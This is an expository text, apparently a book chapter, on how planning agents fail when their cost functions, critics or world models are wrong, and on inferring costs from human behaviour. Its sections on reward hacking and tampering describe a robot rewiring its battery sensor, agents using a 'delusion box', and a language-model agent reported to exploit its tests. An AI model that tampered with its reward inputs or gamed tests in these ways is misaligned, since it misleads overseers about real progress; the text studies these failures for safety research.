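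Even the complete human program might not be enough to make an AI behave well. Byrnes allows that a person may become kind only by growing up in a human body and a human community, at human speed, conditions that developers could hardly reproduce for an AI. Leventov points out that people's drives also go wrong in surroundings evolution never prepared them for, such as social media and cults. He doubts that anyone can correct this within each individual, and expects AI, too, to need laws and incentives that make good behaviour worthwhile.

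## What planning does with errors in the cost

Nobody has a complete formula for kindness, so any cost term about people will misjudge some situations. The critic and the world model will make mistakes too. Planning can make even small errors harmful, though they would do little harm if the agent picked plans at random, because a planner compares thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. That prediction may be low because the plan is good or because the agent underestimates its cost.

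### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

Suppose a robot compares several plans with the same true cost, and its cost estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the robot picks the plan with the lowest estimate, so on average it underestimates that plan's cost by about 0.85 with three plans, 1.5 with 10 and 3.2 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and warned that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

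Plans usually differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If the true costs of the 1,000 plans also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the lowest estimate has, on average, an estimated cost 4.6 below the mean and a true cost 2.3 below it. The robot gets half the advantage it predicted, but searching still lowers its true cost.

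This depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose instead that the robot underestimates the cost of about one plan in 1,000 by 10 and estimates the rest exactly. Among 10 plans there is usually no such error, and the robot gains about 1.5 over an average plan. Among 10,000 plans there are about ten such errors, and the robot almost certainly picks one of the misjudged plans. It again gains only about 1.5, compared with 3.9 without the errors. If the misjudged plans are also worse than average, for example because the model fails to predict collisions, searching more plans can leave the robot worse off.

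Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this with Bayesian statistics, which moves each estimate towards the average and moves unreliable estimates further. If true costs have a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, the robot should keep 1/(1 + σ²) of a plan's apparent advantage over the average. A familiar plan with σ = 1 that looks 2 better than average keeps an advantage of 1. An unfamiliar plan with σ = 3 that looks 4 better keeps only 0.4, so the robot now prefers the familiar one.

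If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction reduces the disappointment but doesn't change the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to limit the loss from a wrong choice. The robot also needs a measure of how unreliable its estimates are, which is hardest to get for plans unlike any it has tried.

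### What happens to features the cost leaves out

When a cost function omits a feature, the resulting error grows as the agent optimizes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes and a robot's proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

For example, let people's utility be U = ln x₁ + ln x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 1, and let the proxy count only x₁.

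| x₁ (the proxy) | x₂ (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

If the robot starts at x₁ = 0.10, the proxy and the utility rise together until the even split. After that, the utility falls without limit. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.009 and lowers the utility by 2.3.

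Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state under this kind of optimization, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad, meaning that for any level of utility u, the robot eventually pushes people below it:

- For every u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
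- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.

They also prove that without the first condition, the result doesn't hold for every proxy. Diminishing returns satisfy that condition, given some technical assumptions. If the utility in the example were x₁ + x₂, it would always be 1 and the robot could do no harm. If something kept x₂ from falling below 0.4, the original utility would drop only from −1.39 to −1.43.

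In one example, an online platform values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of its community. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of these eventually leaves the platform worse off than at the start, no matter which two are included.

The theorem concerns a robot that keeps optimizing the proxy until it can't improve it any further. It doesn't estimate how soon the losses begin. A robot carrying a cup across a room doesn't have the time or resources to fully minimize any cost, but a more capable agent might.

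### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on a proxy and badly by the true measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it a formal definition. If J is the expected total reward of a policy, a proxy is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

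If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so an agent can never lower its true reward by raising its proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
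| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The safe cases stop being safe if the robot can choose at random. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails, has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The worse policy therefore has the higher proxy reward.

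Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't relax this condition. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down.

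Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the disagreement concerns behaviour that no search is likely to find. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Their results assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't directly cover the continuous movements of a robot arm.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which compares the agent with a reference policy such as existing human behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition as requiring that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable if optimizing it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

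The table of x₁ and x₂ shows why the correlation is not enough. If all the recorded behaviour has x₁ between 0.1 and 0.5, a designer who checks the proxy against the recordings will find that it ranks them exactly as the utility does. Yet optimizing the proxy leads to a worse result than any in the recordings.

### How the critic learns and where it has to guess

Written as a formula, the training loss of LeCun's simplest critic is

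L = ‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

where s[τ] is a past state and s[τ+δ] is the state some time later. This loss teaches the critic the average cost that followed similar states. Suppose a robot falls on one in a hundred trips past a staircase, at a cost of 100. The right prediction is 1. But there is a 61% chance that 50 recorded trips include no fall, and the critic then learns to predict 0.

LeCun also lets the memory store states that the world model only imagined during planning. These states give the critic more examples but pass on the world model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot will get past the staircase, the critic learns from a cost that no sensor measured.

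Byrnes raised two problems of generalization, one with the frozen classifier on new scenes and the other with the critic on new plans. Both would be difficult even if new cases arrived at random. The agent's search makes the cases adversarial, because it favours those whose cost is most underestimated.

For the classifier, Byrnes imagines an AI that likes films of happy people because they set off its social drives. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain changes of texture raise the score enormously. The AI has found an adversarial example, which is an input optimized to make a network give a wrong answer, and the network it fools is inside the AI itself. For the critic, he considers an AI that can invent new technology and so has access to plans that would change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic greatly underestimates the cost of one such plan, the search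 is likely to find that plan, and the AI will treat it as a brilliant idea.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, describe what happens when a planner uses gradients. They write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus the model's optimism ε. The direction in which the planner changes the plan is then

−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε

The first part improves the plan, and the second lowers its predicted cost relative to its true cost. The planner can't separate the two because it computes only their sum. When the plan is already nearly as good as it can be, the first part is small, and further steps mostly lower the predicted cost without improving the plan.

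### Telling a wrong cost from a wrong critic or world model

A plan with a low predicted cost can turn out badly for three reasons. Let ŝ be the state that the world model predicts and s the state that the robot actually reaches. Let V(s) be the intrinsic cost that really follows from s, and H(s) the cost that well-informed people would assign to the outcome. If the planner relies on the critic's estimate TC(ŝ), the total error is

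H(s) − TC(ŝ) = [H(s) − V(s)] + [V(s) − TC(s)] + [TC(s) − TC(ŝ)]

The three bracketed terms are the errors of the intrinsic cost, the critic and the world model. The robot with the cup could encounter all three.

| What is wrong | Example | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The world model | It predicts that the cup will stay upright in a fast turn, but the cup tips over | The next observation differs from the prediction |
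| The critic | The robot leaves the cup at the edge of a table, and the critic doesn't expect it to fall | The intrinsic cost rises later |
| The intrinsic cost | The robot scratches the table, and no cost term covers scratches | It can't, because everything went as predicted |

The agent can correct the first two faults by adjusting its world model or critic after a plan fails, but the third gives it no failure to learn from. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled, collecting bonus items, instead of following the course. Better predictions would only have helped it collect more items.

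Agents built on language models can have the same fault. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. The agent appears able to complete longer tasks if METR counts exploiting the test as success rather than failure. The test is a proxy for doing the work. These agents don't plan the way LeCun proposes, so the result concerns proxies in general rather than latent planners.

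### Tampering with the inputs of a fixed cost

LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable, but the agent can still change its inputs. Suppose a robot's battery is at 30%, and the cost at each step is the amount by which the sensor's reading falls short of 80%. Charging adds five percentage points per step, so recharging to 80% has a total cost of 0.45 + 0.40 + … + 0 = 2.25. The robot could instead connect a wire that makes the sensor read 80% from then on, which takes one step and has a total cost of 0.5. If the world model predicts this correctly, the planner chooses the wire, and the battery runs down while the cost stays at zero.

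Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which the agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the model judging its performance.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered an extreme case in which idealized agents had a "delusion box" that let them replace their observations with any others they liked. They argued that agents that seek reward, a goal or accurate predictions would use the box, but that an agent that seeks knowledge would not, because the box teaches it nothing about the world.

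In a 2021 paper on reward tampering, Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent that judges future states by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite it, since rewriting it wouldn't make those states better by the present function. LeCun's planner judges predicted states this way. To remove the incentive to tamper with the inputs, Everitt and colleagues suggested basing the reward on what the agent believes about the actual state of the world.

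Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the agent's state captured its effects. In LeCun's agent, this would require a charged battery and a rewired sensor to have different latent representations. But a clean floor and a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens may produce the same image. The agent can distinguish them only if its representation includes the memory of putting the photograph there, and a designer who wants to penalize the tampering has to find that memory.

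Leventov adds that a robot that can tamper with itself could also alter the "immutable" cost module. Fixing the module during training doesn't protect the hardware it runs on.

### Longer searches in latent planners

Longer searches can lower the success rate of the planners described earlier. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method with published world models and carried out the current plan after every round of the search. With DINO-WM on Wall, the task with two rooms and a door, success peaked at 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

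By the 30th round, the planner's plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the earlier plan with the later one, the model assigned the lower cost to the later plan, which failed. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six on at most 8%. Longer searches are therefore not always harmful, but a developer has to carry out the intermediate plans to find out whether they are.

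Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both and underestimated changes in position by half, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's prediction error on the training data looked normal. After further training on corrected positions, 82% of the final plans succeeded.

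The predictions were also little help in detecting bad plans. Both the predicted cost and the distance between the predicted final state and the training data were hardly better than guessing at separating plans that succeeded from plans that failed. This is understandable, because the planner had chosen both kinds of plan for predicted final states that looked convincing.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a gradient planner. They used a three-level H-JEPA to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, and measured the latent distance between the image the robot reached and its current subgoal. Over the first 10 steps of optimization, this distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the predicted and measured distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

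A mathematical guarantee is possible, but it requires a very good model. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves that the expected loss from choosing a single action with the model, compared with the best action, is at most

2c₀ · max over a of √R(a)

where c₀ is a constant and R(a) is the model's expected training error for action a. For a plan of T steps, the limit is about T times as high. The maximum matters here, because a small average error isn't enough. The model has to be accurate for every action the planner might choose, including those that are rare in the training data.

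### Remedies for model errors

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall. The success rates are for a single plan without replanning.

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None, 30 rounds of search | 39% |
| Keep every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Check the planned actions against the predicted states | 76% |
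| Train the model on corrected positions | 82% |

An ensemble, such as the five predictors in the table, is a common way to make a planner pessimistic. The planner adds a penalty for disagreement to the average predicted cost:

C = mean + κ·(standard deviation)

Suppose the predictors give plan A an average cost of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and plan B an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. With κ = 1, the penalized costs are 3.2 and 4, so the robot chooses plan A. If plan B's true cost is 2, the robot has rejected a better plan because it was unfamiliar. An ensemble also takes more computation and misses errors that all its members share, a particular risk if they learned from the same faulty data.

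Of the repairs that left the model unchanged, Tian and colleagues' own was the most successful. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and infers the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then adds a penalty if the inferred sum differs from the planned one. This increased planning time by at most 3.1%. However, it brought no significant gain where the ordinary search already worked well, and in one version of Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52% on a small set of problems.

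Replanning also corrects many errors. On Wall, with searches of only 10 rounds, the ordinary planner succeeded in 88% of cases by its second plan, compared with 89% with the check. But on a task with a robot arm and a cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. Replanning can help only if the robot survives its first bad plan and can recover from the state that plan leaves it in.

Developers can also retrain the model on the planner's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly adds corrected versions of the planner's trajectories to the training data, so that the model learns about the states the search tends to reach. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the model after every action the robot takes. Both methods require running plans that may be bad, either in the real world or in simulation. If an update changes the encoder, it may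 also change what a fixed cost function measures.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A planner can avoid many errors by considering only plans that resemble recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested this at 300 points in the maze. At each point, the same model chose among eight plans from one source, and the researchers carried out all eight to see which was best. Random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time.

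| Source of the plans | How often the model chose the best | Distance to the subgoal after the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27% | 30.1 |
| A network that proposes plans for the goal | 22% | 23.0 |

The model was best at comparing recorded actions, yet its choices got the robot less close to the subgoal than those from the search. The recordings matched the robot's situation but not its goal, so there was often no good plan to choose. The proposal network had learned from recordings which actions lead from one state to another, and so provided plans that were both familiar and aimed at the goal. Liu and colleagues also allow a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal:

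J(a) = C(a) + (λ/d)·‖a − a_prop‖²

Here a_prop is the proposed plan and d is the number of values in it. A large λ keeps the plan close to the recordings, while a small one lets the planner exploit the model again.

Staying near known behaviour can also protect against a wrong cost. If the robot in the example with x₁ and x₂ is not allowed to raise x₁ above 0.5, the highest value in its recordings, optimizing the proxy leads to the even split, which is the best result. But, as Byrnes pointed out, the robot then can't find solutions nobody has tried.

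### Limiting the search or changing the cost

The planner can also search less thoroughly. A quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximizing reward, picks at random from the best fraction q of the plans that a familiar policy would produce. This limits the damage from a wrong cost because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the familiar policy. If that policy causes an average hidden harm of h, the quantilizer causes an average of at most h/q.

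The protection also reduces the benefit. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans of differing quality, choosing at random from the best tenth lowers the average underestimate from 2.3 to 1.2, and the real gain over an average plan falls by the same amount.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that very capable agents need such a limit. They consider agents that know their environment and pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, such agents cause catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in their model, because a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

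The right amount is hard to find. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the robot should stop at the even split, but the designer can work this out only from the full utility function, which the proxy was supposed to replace. On Wall, Tian and colleagues could choose when to stop because they could measure success on a separate set of problems. Nobody has such a measure for a cost term about people's wellbeing.

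Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies that address the omitted features directly. In the first, the robot leaves every feature outside its proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain for people. They acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of features would be hard. In the second, people regularly update the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case, the robot does so much damage between updates that switching it off immediately is the best choice.

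If the robot doesn't waste resources, however, people can choose the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use, and small changes then make people better off. In the example, they would start with x₁ at 0.1 and switch to x₂ if x₁ rose above one half. Choosing attributes this way conflicts with LeCun's requirement that nobody modify the intrinsic cost from outside. The configurator could change the weights of existing terms, but it couldn't add a term for something the designer had forgotten.

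## Inferring a cost from unlabelled behaviour

A designer who forgot to include scratches in the cost could notice the omission by watching people lift chairs instead of dragging them and put mats under hot pans. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) automates this by searching for a reward, or a cost, that would explain recorded behaviour.

### From behaviour to a cost

A typical IRL procedure has five steps:

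1. The program records which states a person passed through and which actions they took.
2. The designer chooses features f that the cost may depend on, so that c(s) = w·f(s) with unknown weights w.
3. The designer assumes how well the person optimizes. The first methods, around 2000, assumed perfect choices. Most later ones assume that people are "noisily rational", so that P(a|s) is proportional to exp(−β·Q(s, a)). Here Q is the total cost to expect after action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.
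4. The program starts with a guess for w and calculates how a person with these costs would behave.
5. If the simulated person meets a feature more often than the real one did, the program raises its weight. If less often, it lowers the weight. It repeats this until the two match.

Suppose that a person walks around a rug in four steps on nine trips out of ten, and crosses it in two steps on the tenth. Each step costs 1, and crossing the rug costs an unknown extra amount w. Under the noisy model, exp(β·(w − 2)) = 9, so w = 2 + ln(9)/β.

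| Assumption about the person | Inferred cost of crossing the rug |
|---|---|
| Almost never picks the worse route (very large β) | Just over 2 |
| Picks the better route fairly reliably (β = 2) | 3.1 |
| Picks it less reliably (β = 1) | 4.2 |
| Tends to pick the worse route (β = −1) | −0.2 |

The last row implies that the person slightly enjoys walking on the rug and is bad at choosing routes. The ten trips don't rule this out.

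The scale of the costs is also uncertain, because only the product of β and Q affects behaviour. If a designer doubles all the costs and halves β, the model predicts the same trips. This becomes a problem when the designer adds the inferred cost to a battery term, because someone then has to choose their relative weight.

### Two costs, one behaviour

Many costs fit even if the person never makes a mistake. A cost of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious family of alternatives. Let Φ assign a number, called a potential, to every state, with 0 for final states. The new cost is

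c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a person walks from the hall to the garden through the kitchen instead of the living room. Let Φ be 2 in the hall, 6 in the kitchen, 1 in the living room and 0 in the garden, and ignore discounting.

| Step | Cost c | Cost c′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 |
| Kitchen to garden | 1 | 1 + 0 − 6 = −5 |
| **Total through the kitchen** | **2** | **0** |
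| Hall to living room | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Living room to garden | 3 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| **Total through the living room** | **4** | **2** |

The formula adds each room's potential when the person enters and subtracts it when they leave, which lowers the cost of every route from the hall by exactly 2. The kitchen route is best under both costs, so an observer can't tell whether the person dislikes entering kitchens. But the two costs aren't equivalent for a planner that looks only one step ahead, because under c′ it would choose the living room.

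Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based term to a reward never changes the best behaviour. Apart from positive rescaling, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment. They used this to explain some well-known bugs in hand-written rewards. In one case, researchers rewarded a program for progress towards a goal while it was learning to ride a bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again on every lap. A potential-based reward adds up to zero over a closed loop if the agent doesn't discount.

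Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what could be learned about a reward from unlimited data. Perfect behaviour shows only which actions are best in each state, so any reward with the same best actions fits. Noisily rational behaviour reveals more, because a person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It still doesn't determine potential-based terms or how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes.

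This ambiguity does no harm if the agent works in the same environment and only needs the best policy, but it can do harm elsewhere. Suppose a person carries a glass over a wet floor and spills it half the time. One cost function assigns 2 to a spill and 0 to a safe arrival, while another assigns −8 to a spill and 10 to a safe arrival. Both explain the person's behaviour equally well because the expected cost is 1 under each. On a drier floor, where one glass in ten spills, the expected costs are 0.2 and 8.2, and a robot with the second cost function would prefer to spill.

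Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can be essentially arbitrary in another, for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. This result requires letting the reward depend on the state an action leads to. They suggest observing people in several environments, since each can remove some of the ambiguity. Their theorems also assume that the designer's model of the person is correct, and they acknowledge that people are rarely rational, either perfectly or with random errors.

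### Separating aims from mistakes

People often make systematic mistakes, such as planning too optimistically or letting irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine can infer about a person's preferences if it doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The machine observes only the resulting policy, p(R). For any reward, some planner produces that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

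Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A person may, for example, want to lose weight but eat biscuits every night.

| Assumed aim | Assumed planner | Length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Lose weight, with some pleasure from biscuits | Mostly sensible, with weak self-control at night | Long |
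| None | Produces exactly this behaviour whatever the aim | Short |
| Do at each moment exactly what the person does | Picks the best action at each moment | Short |
| Avoid at each moment exactly what the person does | Picks the worst action at each moment | Short |
| The opposite of the first row | The opposite of the first row | About as long as the first |

The useless explanations are short because they need little more than a list of what the person does. Any valid pair of planner and reward must contain at least that much information, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the list. The sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so simplicity favours the useless ones. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible aims from their exact opposites, since reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols.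 Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this either. The possible harm is large because, whatever policy a robot follows, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in the argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. They argue that this won't happen in any reasonable language, but their claim that the sensible explanation is longer remains a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes.

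Several replies accept the theorem and add information. In their own reply, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. A designer could build in these "normative assumptions". Armstrong and Mindermann consider one attempt promising, in which a model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors.

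Another reply is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard to apply, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. A designer can also ask people what they want, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of the questions can influence them.

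Restricting what the cost can depend on also helps. A weighted sum of five features usually can't reward exactly what one person does at every moment, which excludes the third and fourth rows of the table. It doesn't exclude the last row, so we still have to assume that people get what they want more often than its opposite. That assumption seems modest for walking around a rug but riskier for gambling or diets.

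### Learning progress from videos of people

Standard IRL needs the person's actions, whereas an ordinary video shows neither forces nor motor commands. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, avoid the need for actions by making a strong assumption about the cost. They treat the last frame of a clip as the person's goal and assign a cost of 1 to every earlier frame. Later frames in a clip should therefore be nearer the goal. Their method, VIP, trains an encoder so that the distance between two images, d, reflects the discounted number of frames between them:

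L = (1 − γ)·E[d(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(1 + γ·d(o′, g) − d(o, g))]

Here o₀ and g are the first and last frames of a clip, and o and o′ are two consecutive frames. (The signs of the two distances in the exponent follow the paper's derivation; its final formula reverses them.) Minimising the first term reduces the distance between the start and the goal. The second term grows quickly if the distance to the goal does not fall by about 1 from one frame to the next. To train a robot, the designer supplies a goal image, and the reward for each step is the reduction in distance, d(o, g) − d(o′, g).

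Ma and colleagues trained VIP on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos, and then froze it. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three cameras, running each candidate plan in the simulator so that errors in a world model couldn't affect the planner. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it compared more plans. With several other encoders, comparing more plans made the results worse. An agent that learned by trial and error reached 40% success with VIP's reward, but solved no tasks when it was rewarded only for success.

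Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm. They compared plain imitation with a version that weighted recorded actions more heavily when they brought the image closer to the goal. R3M is an earlier encoder trained on the same videos with written descriptions.

| Task | Imitation with VIP | Weighted by VIP's reward | Weighted by R3M's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
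| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gains on the last two tasks are large. They suggest that a robot can learn from videos of people which of its recorded movements matter.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found VIP's training loss to be unbounded and hard to optimize, and their later method, *TimeRewarder*, avoids this weakness. In the formula above, if d(o, g) − γ·d(o′, g) equals m at every step, the loss for a clip of T steps is 1 − m·γᵀ. For ten steps and γ = 0.98, the loss is 0.18 when m is 1 and −7.2 when m is 10, so the encoder can keep lowering it by scaling up its distances.

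TimeRewarder instead predicts the signed distance between two frames as a fraction of the video's length, from −1 to 1. The distance is negative when the second frame comes earlier in the video, which gives the network examples of moving backwards even though the videos show only successful attempts. The reward is the predicted distance between consecutive frames, plus a bonus for success.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 videos for each. It achieved near-perfect success on nine of them within 200,000 interactions per task. It also outperformed every method they compared it with, including VIP and the simulator's hand-written reward, on nine tasks. The training videos came from scripted robots in the same simulator, which are much easier to learn from than videos of people. They also tried adding 20 human videos to a single robot video, but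 only on three tasks.

### Detours, different bodies and unseen actions

Time is a poor measure of progress when people pause during a task or slow down to be careful. If a cook stops for 50 frames to answer the phone, every earlier frame seems 50 frames further from the finished meal. When someone walks slowly to avoid spilling a full bowl of soup, the method counts the extra frames as distance still to cover, so a robot earns more reward per step by hurrying.

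Some tasks also require returning to a position that looks the same as before. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches towards a drawer, puts something in and withdraws. The same image appears both four steps and one step before the end, so a network that sees only single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. It could tell the two moments apart if it also received the preceding frames.

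Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, list further problems. A network that has seen only human hands must judge images of a robot gripper, and one that has seen only successful attempts may reward a failure that looks similar. They therefore train a network to predict how points on the relevant objects will move in the next frame. The reward compares predicted with observed movement:

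r[t] = Σ max(0, cos(predicted movement, observed movement)), summed over the points

A point that moves in the predicted direction earns 1, one that is off by 60 degrees earns 0.5, and one that moves the opposite way earns 0. The phone call now affects only the 50 frames in which it happens. The reward depends on how the microwave door moves, not the hand, so the robot's different body matters less. The robot started from ten demonstrations recorded on it, and an hour of practice raised its success rate on a task by over 30%. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones in simulation and on the real robot.

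However, the formula isn't potential-based. Like the circling bicycle, a robot that pushed a door back and forth could in principle earn reward on every forward push and lose nothing on the way back.

*GORDON* (2026) also focuses on objects. It converts video into graphs of the objects in a scene. Its reward measures progress by the distance between the current graph's representation and those of demonstrated goals. In long tasks, it uses changes in this reward over time to find the subtasks.

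None of these methods recovers the actions a video leaves out. A video shows a cup rising but not how hard the hand squeezed it, so a robot must still learn the right grip from its own practice or from demonstrations. A time-based cost also counts a glance to check that the stove is off as wasted time.

### What an intact vase shows

People's surroundings also contain evidence of what they want. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Whoever spent the effort to build it probably doesn't want it knocked down. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. The robot sees only the state of the room when it starts work.

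To infer Alice's reward weights w, the algorithm considers everything she might have done before the robot arrived:

P(s₀|w) = Σ P(past|w), summed over all pasts that end in the observed state s₀

It then adjusts w to make the observed state as likely as possible. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 1 in 2 chance of walking into it on each trip, so it would have survived with a probability of 1 in 32. If she always avoids vases, it would certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore 32 times as likely if she cares. The carpet looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so its state is little evidence of her preference.

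Shah and colleagues call the method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They compared a robot that uses it with one that only follows instructions, one that avoids changing any feature of the room, and one that avoids making states unreachable.

| Task | Instructions only | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
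| Pick apples without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use a battery for the train, as instructed | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Use a battery for the train, without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that avoided changes broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP failed to protect the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers changed RLSP to allow for Alice starting anywhere, it considered more possible routes, and the robot avoided breaking this vase too.

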